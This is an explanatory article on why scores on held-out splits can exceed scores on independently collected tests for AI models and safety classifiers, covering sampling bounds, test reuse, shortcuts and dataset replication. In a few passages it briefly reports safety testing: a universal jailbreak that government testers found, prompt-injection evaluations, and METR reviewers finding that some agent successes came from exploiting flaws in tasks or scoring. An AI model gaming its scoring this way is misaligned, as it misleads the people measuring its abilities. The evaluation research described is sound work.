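# Independently collected test sets and held-out splits in the evaluation of frontier AI models

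## What held-out splits and independently collected tests are

Developers fit a machine-learning model to one set of examples, the training data, and measure how well it works on another set, the test data. The two sets have to be different because a model can score perfectly on its training data just by storing the answers, and such a score doesn't show how well it will do on new examples.

A held-out split is a randomly chosen part of one collected dataset that the developer keeps out of training and uses for testing. The usual way to make one is to shuffle the dataset and divide it, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the "one simple trick" of machine learning. Many developers also set aside a validation set, which they consult while adjusting the model so that the test portion stays unused until the end. *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety classifier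 for prompts in Bangla, is a typical example. Its developers split 10,245 labelled prompts into 7,172 for training, 1,024 for validation and 2,049 for testing. They roughly balanced the portions by source and label, and they kept translations and rewordings of the same prompt in the same portion, since a model that has trained on a prompt has an unfair advantage on its translation.

An independently collected test set comes from a separate run of a collection procedure, usually by other people, and contains no items from the developer's pool. A dataset's collection procedure is everything that produced it: sources, dates, search queries, writers, annotators, instructions, filters and format. The same model can score quite differently on an independently collected test set than on a held-out split.

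### An invented example

Suppose a company wants a classifier that detects harmful requests to its chatbot. In spring it takes 50,000 requests from its own service. Staff find most of the harmful ones by searching the logs for a list of alarming words, and draw the harmless ones at random from ordinary traffic. Twenty annotators at one contractor label everything using an eight-page guide. A script deletes duplicates and anything over 200 words. The company then shuffles the requests, trains on 45,000 and sets 5,000 aside. The classifier is right on 97% of those 5,000.

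In autumn, an outside group, say some fraud investigators and emergency nurses, writes 2,000 requests and labels them using its own guide. The classifier labels 88% of them correctly.

(The numbers are made up but the size is realistic. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* mentions classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled samples, and notes that these can still beat a much larger model that reasons from a written policy.)

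| Part of the procedure | The 5,000 set aside | The 2,000 from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The company's chat logs, as in training | Written from scratch |
| Period | Spring, as in training | Autumn |
| Writers | Users of one chatbot, as in training | Investigators and nurses |
| Selection | The same list of alarming words | No word list |
| Labels | The same annotators and guide | Other people, another guide |
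| Filters | No duplicates, nothing over 200 words | Long requests stay in |
| Format | Short chat messages, as in training | Full paragraphs |

Inflation is the amount by which a score on one test exceeds the score on a comparable test that lacks the advantage in question. The company's score is inflated by nine points. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, because the margin of error is about half a point for the 5,000 requests and about a point and a half for the 2,000.

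The word list probably explains some of it. Most harmful requests in the company's collection contain an alarming word because staff found them by searching for such words. A classifier that only looks for those words will do equally well on the 45,000 requests and the 5,000, but it will miss a harmful request that a nurse has phrased politely. A feature that predicts the right answer in one collection but not in others is called a shortcut.

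Deleting duplicates does not remove regularities that come from how the items were produced. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), which introduces the security reasoning test SafeWebWorld, reports no overlap between its training and test portions, either word for word or in meaning. Very simple methods, such as looking at single words or at the nearest training example, still showed that scores were sensitive to such regularities.

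A random split is about as similar to the training data as a test set can be. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell apart two halves of one set of safety training prompts. The classifier did essentially no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.503. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

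But 88% shouldn't be treated as the classifier's real score. The investigators may have written requests far more devious than any the chatbot will meet. Their guide may also count a question about picking locks as harmful while the company deliberately allows it, in which case they marked the classifier wrong for doing what the company trained it to do. Because the whole procedure changed at once, the score alone doesn't show which change caused the nine-point drop.

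Real outside tests have the same problem. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes classifiers that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and tests them on 42,899 rows from two benchmarks absent from training. The test rows came from new datasets and newer chatbots. Their labels came from the benchmarks' creators, whereas the training labels came from a majority vote of seven judges. The test is a good way to check whether a classifier works elsewhere, but because all these things changed at once, it is hard to tell why a classifier fails.

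### The parts of independence

A third party is a person or body outside the developer that writes, holds, runs or grades a test. Different people can do these jobs, so "independent" may mean several things:

- who wrote the items
- by what procedure they wrote or gathered them
- from which sources
- who keeps the items secret, if anyone does
- who runs the model
- who grades the answers

When a third party downloads a public benchmark and runs a new model on it, only the running of the test is independent. The developer could have trained or tuned the model on the same items and their answers, which are included in the download. The third party's run can still catch a developer who misreports a score or chooses settings that favour the model.

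The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested OpenAI's models with varying degrees of independence. In GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, which is one pattern of attack that gets past a system's safeguards across many requests. This test was only partly independent, because OpenAI provided the malicious cybersecurity queries on which they tried the attack, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the institute ran a more independent test by devising its own set of simulated hacking exercises, in which internet access seems to be on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a test by Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks on AI systems, which used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's own arena.

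Developers can change some parts of a test on their own. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's exposure to old software vulnerabilities had affected its score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. It therefore built an internal version labelled June–August 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page. Using a newer period is a reasonable way to address concerns about old items in the training data, but it doesn't address concerns about who chose the items or marked the results, because everyone involved is still at OpenAI.

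### Where frontier developers test on their own data

The term "held-out split" applies literally to safety classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller automated systems that detect when someone asks the main model for a safeguarded task, or when the model produces something harmful. A probe is a very small classifier that needs less compute and reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). OpenAI added activation classifiers to its safeguards with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra*. Developers train all of these classifiers on labelled examples, and the easiest way to test them is to hold some of those examples back from training.

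Published safety research often uses held-out splits. The dataset in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) has 1,503,284 training instances and a benchmark of 5,000 more, which the developers sampled from the same annotated pool and balanced by type of judgment. This benchmark is a held-out split because it comes from the same pool as the training data, though its name suggests an independently collected test. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a method for repairing the safety of fine-tuned models, divides the prompts of each benchmark about 60 to 40. It states explicitly that its results therefore measure generalization within the suite, not transfer to a different kind of prompt.

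*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test portions. Google DeepMind also made the test deliberately harder by taking the random user traffic for training from one Google product and the traffic for testing from another, and by including very long prompts in the test, although most of the probes had trained only on shorter ones. The simplest probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks inside long prompts. A random split of the short prompts would not have revealed the failure on long ones. However, Kramár and colleagues could only test for changes they had thought of.

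*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a similar fix. Some of the methods used to disguise requests in the test also appeared in the training data, so the researchers built another set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts with methods not used in training.

A safety test for a frontier chatbot can also resemble a held-out split in a looser sense. The chatbot's training data is not a single labelled dataset that could be shuffled and divided, but its developer may buy safety tests from the vendors who supplied training examples, organise both by the same taxonomy of harms, or generate both with the same model. The test can then have a good deal in common with the training data even if none of its items appear there.

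According to its system card, OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in its internal tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions that try to override or redirect a model). OpenAI recognizes this overlap as a problem. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set came from an attacker that had produced no training data, and it built several of its alignment tests after training had ended. A developer's own tests can also make a model look worse than it does in ordinary use. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, for example, consist of conversations in which earlier models had responded badly, so error rates on them are higher.

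Little else is public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* describes the training text as a mixture of publicly available data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and human-generated text. These categories are too broad for an outsider to work out whether the people or models that produced a safety test also wrote training examples. For now, how much such overlap inflates the scores of frontier models must mostly be inferred from cases where researchers control both the training data and the test.

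### Five causes of a difference in scores

When a model does better on its developer's test than on someone else's, there are five explanations to separate:

1. Exposure, also known as contamination: test items or close copies of them reached the model's training data.
2. Repeated use of the test: the developer tried many versions against the same items and kept the best, which is partly the luckiest, much as in the cartoon that Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, cites, where enough colours of jelly bean eventually yield one that correlates with acne.
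3. Shortcuts: the model relies on features that go with the right answer only in the developer's collection, for instance signs of which dataset a prompt came from, as Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, argues for detectors of malicious prompts.
4. Difficulty of the items: the outside items are harder for any model, including one that has never seen either collection.
5. Differences in running or grading: the testers gave the model different tools, time or numbers of attempts, or marked the same answer differently.

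Harder items or stricter grading can create a gap between a developer's score and an outside score even if the developer's score is sound, and how a model is run and graded can affect its score greatly. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours on the same tasks, according to OpenAI's playbook. The playbook also cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skill in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Comparing a developer's score with an outside score therefore means little unless we know that both sides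 ran and graded the model in the same way.

### What a held-out split is good for

The held-out split is still a useful tool. It is cheap because the developer has already paid for the labels, and it is precise because the developer can set aside a few thousand more items at almost no extra cost. It also allows comparisons over time. The company in the example can run each new version of its classifier on the same 5,000 requests and see whether it has improved. These comparisons become somewhat less reliable with repeated use. According to a Google post on machine-learning competitions, once a team changes its model because of a score on the held-out data, the model depends on that data.

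If the data a model will meet in use closely resembles the collected data, a random split may even be the right way to forecast its performance. The blog post *train test split* (2025) argues this from experience. Its author has seen many test sets that mirrored the real setting and predicted performance very well, and says it is common outside academia to keep adding new test data and move old test items into training. The author limits the claim to modest changes in the data. It is harder to apply to a filter against harmful requests, because people trying to get past the filter have a reason to change what they write.

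It is easier to test which of several models is best than to measure how good one model is. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) draw this distinction for systems that generate text, and complain that the field's methods are only good for choosing between models. There is decent evidence that tests can be used to choose. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on the ideas in his book, reports that rankings of image-recognition models carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, although accuracies don't, even between similar datasets.

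Results on a held-out split do not always carry over to new data. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with new samples from similar sources on seven language tasks, and the random split gave the more optimistic result on all seven. The gap was largest in detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, where the language model BERT made 80% fewer errors than random guessing on the random split but only 45% fewer on new text. In labelling parts of speech, the ranking of two models reversed. Removing one component from the system lowered its score on the random split from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930. These differences are small, but a developer who had only the random split would have kept the version that did worse on the new sample. For three of the seven tasks, the new sample was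 a later slice of the same dataset, so a random split can fail to predict results even on new data from the original source.

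## What a random split can estimate in theory

A random split gives quite a strong mathematical guarantee, but it applies only to the collection that the test items came from. The guarantee weakens when developers repeatedly reuse the same items.

### The sampling bound

Suppose a trained classifier makes mistakes on some fraction of all the items that a collection procedure could have produced. Call this fraction the population error. Nobody can observe it directly, so the developer draws n items at random and counts the mistakes on those, which gives the test error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

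$$\Pr\big(|\text{test error} - \text{population error}| > e\big) \le 2\exp(-2ne^2)$$

To prove this bound, we score each item 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, then subtract the population error so that each score has mean zero. For any positive number t, the average of the n scores reaches e only if exp(t × their sum) reaches exp(tne). The chance that a positive quantity reaches a threshold is at most its mean divided by the threshold. Because the items are independent, the mean of exp(t × sum) is a product of n means, each at most exp(t²/8). The chance that the average reaches e is therefore at most exp(nt²/8 − tne), which is smallest at t = 4e, where it equals exp(−2ne²). The same argument gives the same bound for errors in the other direction, and adding the two bounds produces the 2 in front.

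Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95% margin of $e = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which is about ±1.4 points for 10,000 items, ±4.3 for 1,000 and ±13.6 for 100. These margins are somewhat wider than necessary because they have to hold for every possible error rate. For a classifier that is right about 90% of the time, the normal approximation gives ±0.6 points with 10,000 items.

The bound holds for any model, however complicated, and any kind of data, provided the developer fixes the model before looking at the test items. It applies only to the population the items came from. For the chatbot company in the invented example, that population is the requests the same procedure would have gathered in the same spring. Setting aside 50,000 requests instead of 5,000 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still apply only to that population.

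*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The margins for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included, and some pairs of models that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy do not differ significantly in generalized accuracy. This is a useful correction, but what it covers depends on which questions count as similar. If the larger population consists of questions that the same writers might have written under the same instructions, the wider margin still doesn't account for how accuracy might change when other people write the questions.

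### Three parts of a difference in scores

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, give a way to account for what happens when they do. Let S be the old test set and D the population it came from. Let S′ be a new test set from population D′, and let L stand for one model's error on each. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

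This is true by simple algebra, since the middle terms cancel. It is useful because the three brackets have different causes.

The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, is the difference between the model's error on the old test items and its error on the population they came from. If the model were developed independently of those items, this gap would be ordinary sampling error, and the bound above would limit it. The gap can be much larger if developers have tuned the model on the test set or, in the extreme case, trained on it.

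The second bracket is the distribution gap, the difference in the model's expected error between the two populations. This gap is not due to chance, so a larger sample from either population would measure it more precisely but not reduce it.

The third bracket is sampling error in the new test set, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap. Because the new items didn't exist when the developer built the model, the guarantee applies in full. For 10,000 new items, Recht and colleagues estimate this error at no more than about ±1 point at 95% confidence.

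The chatbot company's classifier had 3% error on the old test and 12% on the new one, so the left-hand side is −9 points. Most of that is some mixture of adaptivity and distribution, but we can't work out the mixture from one model's two scores.

The adaptivity gap includes both exposure and repeated use of the test. The distribution gap includes both shortcuts and harder items, so even a perfect measurement of it would not show whether the classifier had learned a shortcut or the outside items were just harder. The formula leaves out differences in running or grading because it assumes that L means the same thing on both sides.

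Recht and colleagues tested many models from about a decade of research. If developers had gradually fitted their models to the old test, later models should owe more of their scores to that fitting and improve less on the new test. The researchers found no such pattern on rebuilt versions of two image benchmarks, and concluded that the distribution gap was the likelier explanation for the drops. But they note that the results would look the same if adaptivity accounted for about the same number of points in every model's drop. Ruling this out would take a second test set from the same random draw as the first, kept hidden for years. They knew of none for either benchmark.

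### A classifier with a shortcut

The distribution gap can be large even when the sampling bound holds exactly. For example, suppose a classifier relies on format for a share w = 0.4 of items and on the real signal for the other 0.6. Inside the collection, format gives the right answer with probability a = 0.98, perhaps because most of the harmful examples came from one source with distinctive punctuation. Outside the collection, format is uninformative and gives the right answer with probability b = 0.5. The real signal gives the right answer 85% of the time in both settings.

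- Inside the collection, the classifier scores 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 90.2%.
- Outside, it scores 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 71.0%.

The real signal adds the same amount to both scores, so the gap between them is w(a − b) = 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192, or 19.2 percentage points. A developer with 10,000 held-out items would report 90.2%, plus or minus 1.4 points, which would be accurate for the collection.

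Suppose a second classifier ignores format and uses the real signal for every item. It scores 85% both on the held-out split and outside it, which is 5.2 points below the first classifier on the split and 14 points above it outside. A developer who chooses by held-out score will pick the wrong classifier, as could have happened with the two part-of-speech taggers described earlier.

The model also shows how little a gap reveals about its cause. The company's nine points could come from a classifier that relies on a worthless shortcut for about 19% of items. They could equally come from one that relies on format for 40% of items, where format is still right about 75% of the time outside. Both products come to 0.09. (If the format cue pointed the wrong way in the new collection, b would be below 0.5 and the gap would be larger still.)

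### Treating collections as the sample

The discussion so far has considered only two populations. An evaluator may instead care about performance on the next collection, whoever makes it. In that case the collections are a sample, and the number of collections matters as well as the number of items.

Say a model is right 90% of the time on average over all such collections, and its true score varies from one to the next with a standard deviation of 5 points. (The 5 is an assumption.) With m collections and N items in total, spread evenly, the standard error of the average score in percentage points is approximately

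$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2}{m} + \frac{30^2}{N}}$$

The 30 is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer when the chance of being right is 90%.

| Test items | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 10,000 from one collection | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 from one collection | 5.0 |
| 100 from each of ten collections | 1.8 |
| 1,000 from each of ten collections | 1.6 |
| 100 from each of a hundred collections | 0.6 |

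A thousand items from ten collections are far more informative about the next collection than a million from one. Ten thousand items from a single collection are about as informative as 36 items that each come from a different one. Søgaard and colleagues similarly recommend that future benchmarks for language tasks include several independent test sets, instead of the usual single split or several random splits.

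The calculation assumes that the collections are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any scores we have no reason to expect a higher score on one than on another. The collection that a model trained on breaks this assumption, because the model could learn that collection's shortcuts, so we should expect its score there to be high. Averaging doesn't remove this bias, so we have to leave the home collection out of the average. If it is one of ten collections and its score is 19.2 points too high, as in the shortcut model, including it raises the average by 1.9 points, which is more than the whole standard error.

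Exchangeability can fail in less obvious ways too. Ten test sets amount to fewer than ten independent samples if six of them took their prompts from the same forum. People also build test sets with a particular worry in mind, often that existing tests are too easy, so the sets aren't a random sample of all possible test sets.

### Datasets that a classifier can tell apart

A developer may have plenty of unlabelled items from a new setting, such as the raw traffic of a new product, and want to know how well a classifier will do there without paying for labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for this situation. For a classifier h that sorts items into two classes, with training source S and target T,

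$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda$$

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow. Here ε is the error on each population. To define d, take every pair of classifiers that the learning method could produce, and see how often the two disagree with each other on the source and on the target. The largest difference between those two rates is ½d. The last term, λ, is the combined error on source and target of the single classifier h\* that does best on both together.

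The proof has three steps:

1. The error of h on the target is at most the error of h\* there, plus how often h and h\* disagree there.
2. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their errors there.

Adding these up gives the bound.

d is useful in practice because estimating it requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler version by mixing equal numbers of source and target items and training a classifier to tell which dataset each item came from. If the best such classifier is right with probability p, half the divergence is 2p − 1. This term is zero when the classifier can do no better than chance, as with the two random halves of a set of safety prompts mentioned earlier. It is 1 when the classifier is always right, and the bound then allows any target error.

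The bound is only an upper limit. When a dataset is easy to tell apart from a model's training data, the theory can't guarantee that the model will do well on it, but the model still may. A classifier may separate two datasets by the style of their quotation marks, for example, which may have no effect on a safety classifier's predictions. In the part-of-speech experiment, Søgaard and colleagues note, a simple classifier based on common words could tell the development data from the new sample 69% of the time, so half the simple divergence is about 38 points. Yet the tagger lost less than 4 points on the new sample. (The comparison is rough because tagging has more than two classes.) The same classifier could tell two sections of the original corpus apart 64% of the time.

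Low separability isn't enough for reassurance either, because λ can still be large and can't be estimated from unlabelled data. Suppose the chatbot company and the outside group label the same requests, each by its own guide. The divergence is zero because the requests are identical. But if the groups disagree on 10% of requests, every possible classifier is wrong about each of those according to one group or the other, so λ is at least 10 points.

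### How repeated use wears out a test set

The sampling bound requires the developer to fix the model before seeing the test items. The developer can test many models as long as all of them are fixed in advance. As Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder*, the chance that any of k such models has a score that is off by more than e is at most $2k\exp(-2ne^2)$. The margin of error therefore grows slowly with the number of models. With 10,000 items, it is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million.

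When many models are scored on a small test, the margin of error is much wider. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. Even if the entrants had fixed every model in advance, the margin that holds for all those scores at once with 95% confidence would be about 25 points.

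Entrants look at a test score, change their model and try again, so the new model is no longer independent of the test items and the proof no longer applies.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A competitor submits 1,000 lists of coin flips, keeps the 500 or so that scored above half, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each kept list was right slightly more than half the time by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. The resulting list should score about 61% on those 4,000 labels and 50% on any others. Under this attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows like √(k/n) for k submissions and n labels, much faster than it does for models fixed in advance.

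An analyst can get an inflated held-out score without cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who follows a common procedure that looks sound. The analyst has 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 attributes, and all of it is random noise. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the training data and show the same correlation in the held-out data. A classifier that combines the best 500 scores over 63% on the held-out data, though its true accuracy is 50%. The analyst's mistake was to use the same held-out data to select the attributes and to grade the classifier.

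Dwork and colleagues' remedy, called Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. When the training and held-out results roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out result with random noise added. In the simulation, this prevented the overfitting. The number of questions an analyst can safely ask is exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the two results disagree on only a few of them.

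Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is even simpler. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a leaderboard with a margin of 0.01 can change only about a hundred times, regardless of the number of submissions. The competition therefore has relatively few possible histories, and the ordinary bound can cover every model in all of them, so the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

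The Ladder may also explain why real test sets last as long as they do. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small.

### Reuse in practice

The best evidence of how much this happens when people aren't trying to demonstrate it comes from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, used for the scores competitors see during the competition, and a private part, used once to decide the winner. Both parts come from the same collection, so the distribution gap should be zero, and any consistent difference between the two scores is a fairly clean measure of the adaptivity gap.

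*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found surprisingly little overfitting. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, which had between about 5,900 and 35,200 submissions each, the two scores rose together almost one for one. Among the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most adapted, public scores were about a point too high in one of the four competitions.

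That isn't quite zero, but the effects were typically under one percentage point. With test sets this large, even tiny differences are statistically detectable. The differences were less consistent with chance among the top entries than among each team's first attempt, as one would expect if there was some adaptation.

Roelofs and colleagues set aside a few competitions with large gaps. One had a split that wasn't really random, another had a public test set of only 90 items, and a third had about 4,000 test items that all came from recordings of seven people's brain activity, so it was closer to seven small collections than to 4,000 independent items. Dropping outliers after seeing the results is never ideal, but the sampling bound guarantees little in any of these cases. The first and third lack independent random items, and the margin for 90 items is about ±14 points. The researchers tentatively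 suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting.

More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) broke the rule on purpose in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 settings of the hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate that developers make before training), then picked the best setting once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score inflated results on every task, but the inflation was often small compared with other sources of noise, such as which items landed in which split. When they tuned all the models on the test set, the rankings barely changed. They stress that it is still unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data.

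These effects may be mild because ordinary development carries little information out of the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure overfitting by the length of the description needed to convey the model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. A model that someone could describe to this referee in a few lines can contain little information about the quirks of 10,000 test items.

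These reassuring results may not carry over to current language-model benchmarks. Kaggle's leaderboards rank entries by one number, whereas many language-model benchmarks report results on each of several tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that reporting several results weakens the Ladder's protection. Different weightings of the tasks can favor different submissions, so far more submissions can set a record under some weighting and leak a little information about the test set. For a fixed number of tasks, the test size needed still grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions k. But once the number of tasks is around log k, the test size needed grows like √k.

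Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four real benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending prompts to one of two language models, and a vote among the rules produced the final entry. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the gap between the reused and fresh halves of the benchmark at the 90th percentile of trials averaged about 4 points. When it showed the results on each task for any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all of them, the gap was about 8 points, and in 95% of trials the attacker came first on the reused half but not on the fresh one. The attacks took an abnormally large number of submissions (2,048 on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others), and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

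### The size of the distribution gap

Researchers have bounds, remedies and a good deal of reassuring data for the adaptivity gap, but no equivalent for the distribution gap, because its size depends on facts about the other collection. The shortcut model gives the gap as w(a − b), but measuring b, the shortcut's accuracy outside the original collection, requires items from outside it. The 5-point spread between collections was an assumption, and replacing it with a measured one requires several collections. Ben-David and colleagues' λ depends on how people would label items from both sources.

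Søgaard and colleagues tried to get round this by dividing the existing data in deliberately unfair ways. They trained on short sentences and tested on the longest ones, and they also searched for test portions that were as different as possible from the rest. Both kinds of split came closer than random splits to the results on new samples. But the long-sentence split was still too optimistic on five of the seven tasks, and the most-different split on four. On some of the other tasks the unfair splits were too pessimistic, and without the new samples no one could have told which tasks had which error.

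## Test sets rebuilt by the original procedure

Measuring the distribution gap requires new data. The most cautious way to get it is dataset replication: building a new test set by following an existing dataset's documented procedure as closely as possible. If scores still drop, the cause can't be an obvious change such as different writers or a different definition of the right answer.

Recht and colleagues replicated two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had competed on both for about ten years, so if people overfit to test sets, they should have done so on these two.

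### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Its creators took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords, and paid students to pick out the usable ones. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and drew new images from the same keywords in nearly the same proportions. The proportions mattered because the most common keyword for aeroplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber", and a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One researcher took the students' role and selected about 9,000 candidates using the original instructions. Another took the original researchers' role and removed the unclear ones. The team also removed anything that closely resembled an image in the old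 training or test data, and released the final 2,000 images as CIFAR-10.1.

ImageNet was harder to copy. The standard version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, plus a validation set of 50,000 that most papers use as the test set. Nearly all of the validation images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so Recht and colleagues searched Flickr with the same kinds of query. They chose photos from just after the original collection period, mostly from the year starting in July 2012, because the ImageNet team might have used up the good photos from the original years. This gave them 208,145 candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 images and ticked the ones that showed a given class, as in the original project. The researchers sampled ten images per class to make the new test set, ImageNet-V2, and checked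 all 10,000 by eye. In one draft, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues, so the researchers replaced some of them with photos of live sharks.

They ran no models on either set until it was finished. Every model then did worse on the new images.

| Benchmark and model | Old test, % | New test, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
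| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (weakest) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and, for neural networks, by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet drop with roughly five years of progress. But the rankings hardly changed. No model moved more than four places among the 34 tested on CIFAR-10, or more than five among the 67 tested on ImageNet. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, but the top four were within about a tenth of a point of each other.

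Random splits did not reveal these drops. Recht and colleagues made five new splits of the original CIFAR-10 data and retrained three models on each. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the new splits, close to its score on the official one, but 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. A similar experiment with ImageNet gave the same result.

The researchers also tested some less interesting explanations for the CIFAR-10 drop:

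- About 8% of the old test images are near-duplicates of other CIFAR-10 images, and models get almost all of these right. Leaving them out would lower a score of 93% to only about 92.4%.
- Retuning a VGG model for the new images raised its score from 85.3% to 85.8% at best.
- Adding half of the new images to the training data raised another VGG score from 84.9% to at most 85.4% on the other half.
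- Nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest. On average they did slightly better on the new ones, although there were only 115 of those.

They also trained a classifier to tell old CIFAR-10 images from new ones, and it was right at most 53.1% of the time. By the separability test described earlier, the two sets are almost the same. A developer with only unlabelled new images would probably have expected similar scores, and a typical network would have lost 8 points. (The classifier trained on only 3,200 images, so a better one might have found a difference.)

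### Slopes above 1

On both benchmarks, a straight line predicts a model's new accuracy from its old accuracy quite well. In percentages, the fitted lines are

$$\text{CIFAR-10: new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet: new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

A slope of 1.69 means that a model that scores one point higher on the old test tends to score 1.69 points higher on the new one. The growing overfitting described earlier would give a slope below 1 or a curve that flattens at the top, and Recht and colleagues found neither.

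Despite the slope, the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate grew by a larger factor on the new data than the weakest model's. It nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's about doubled, from 16.7% to 32.1%.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty and each classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

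$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

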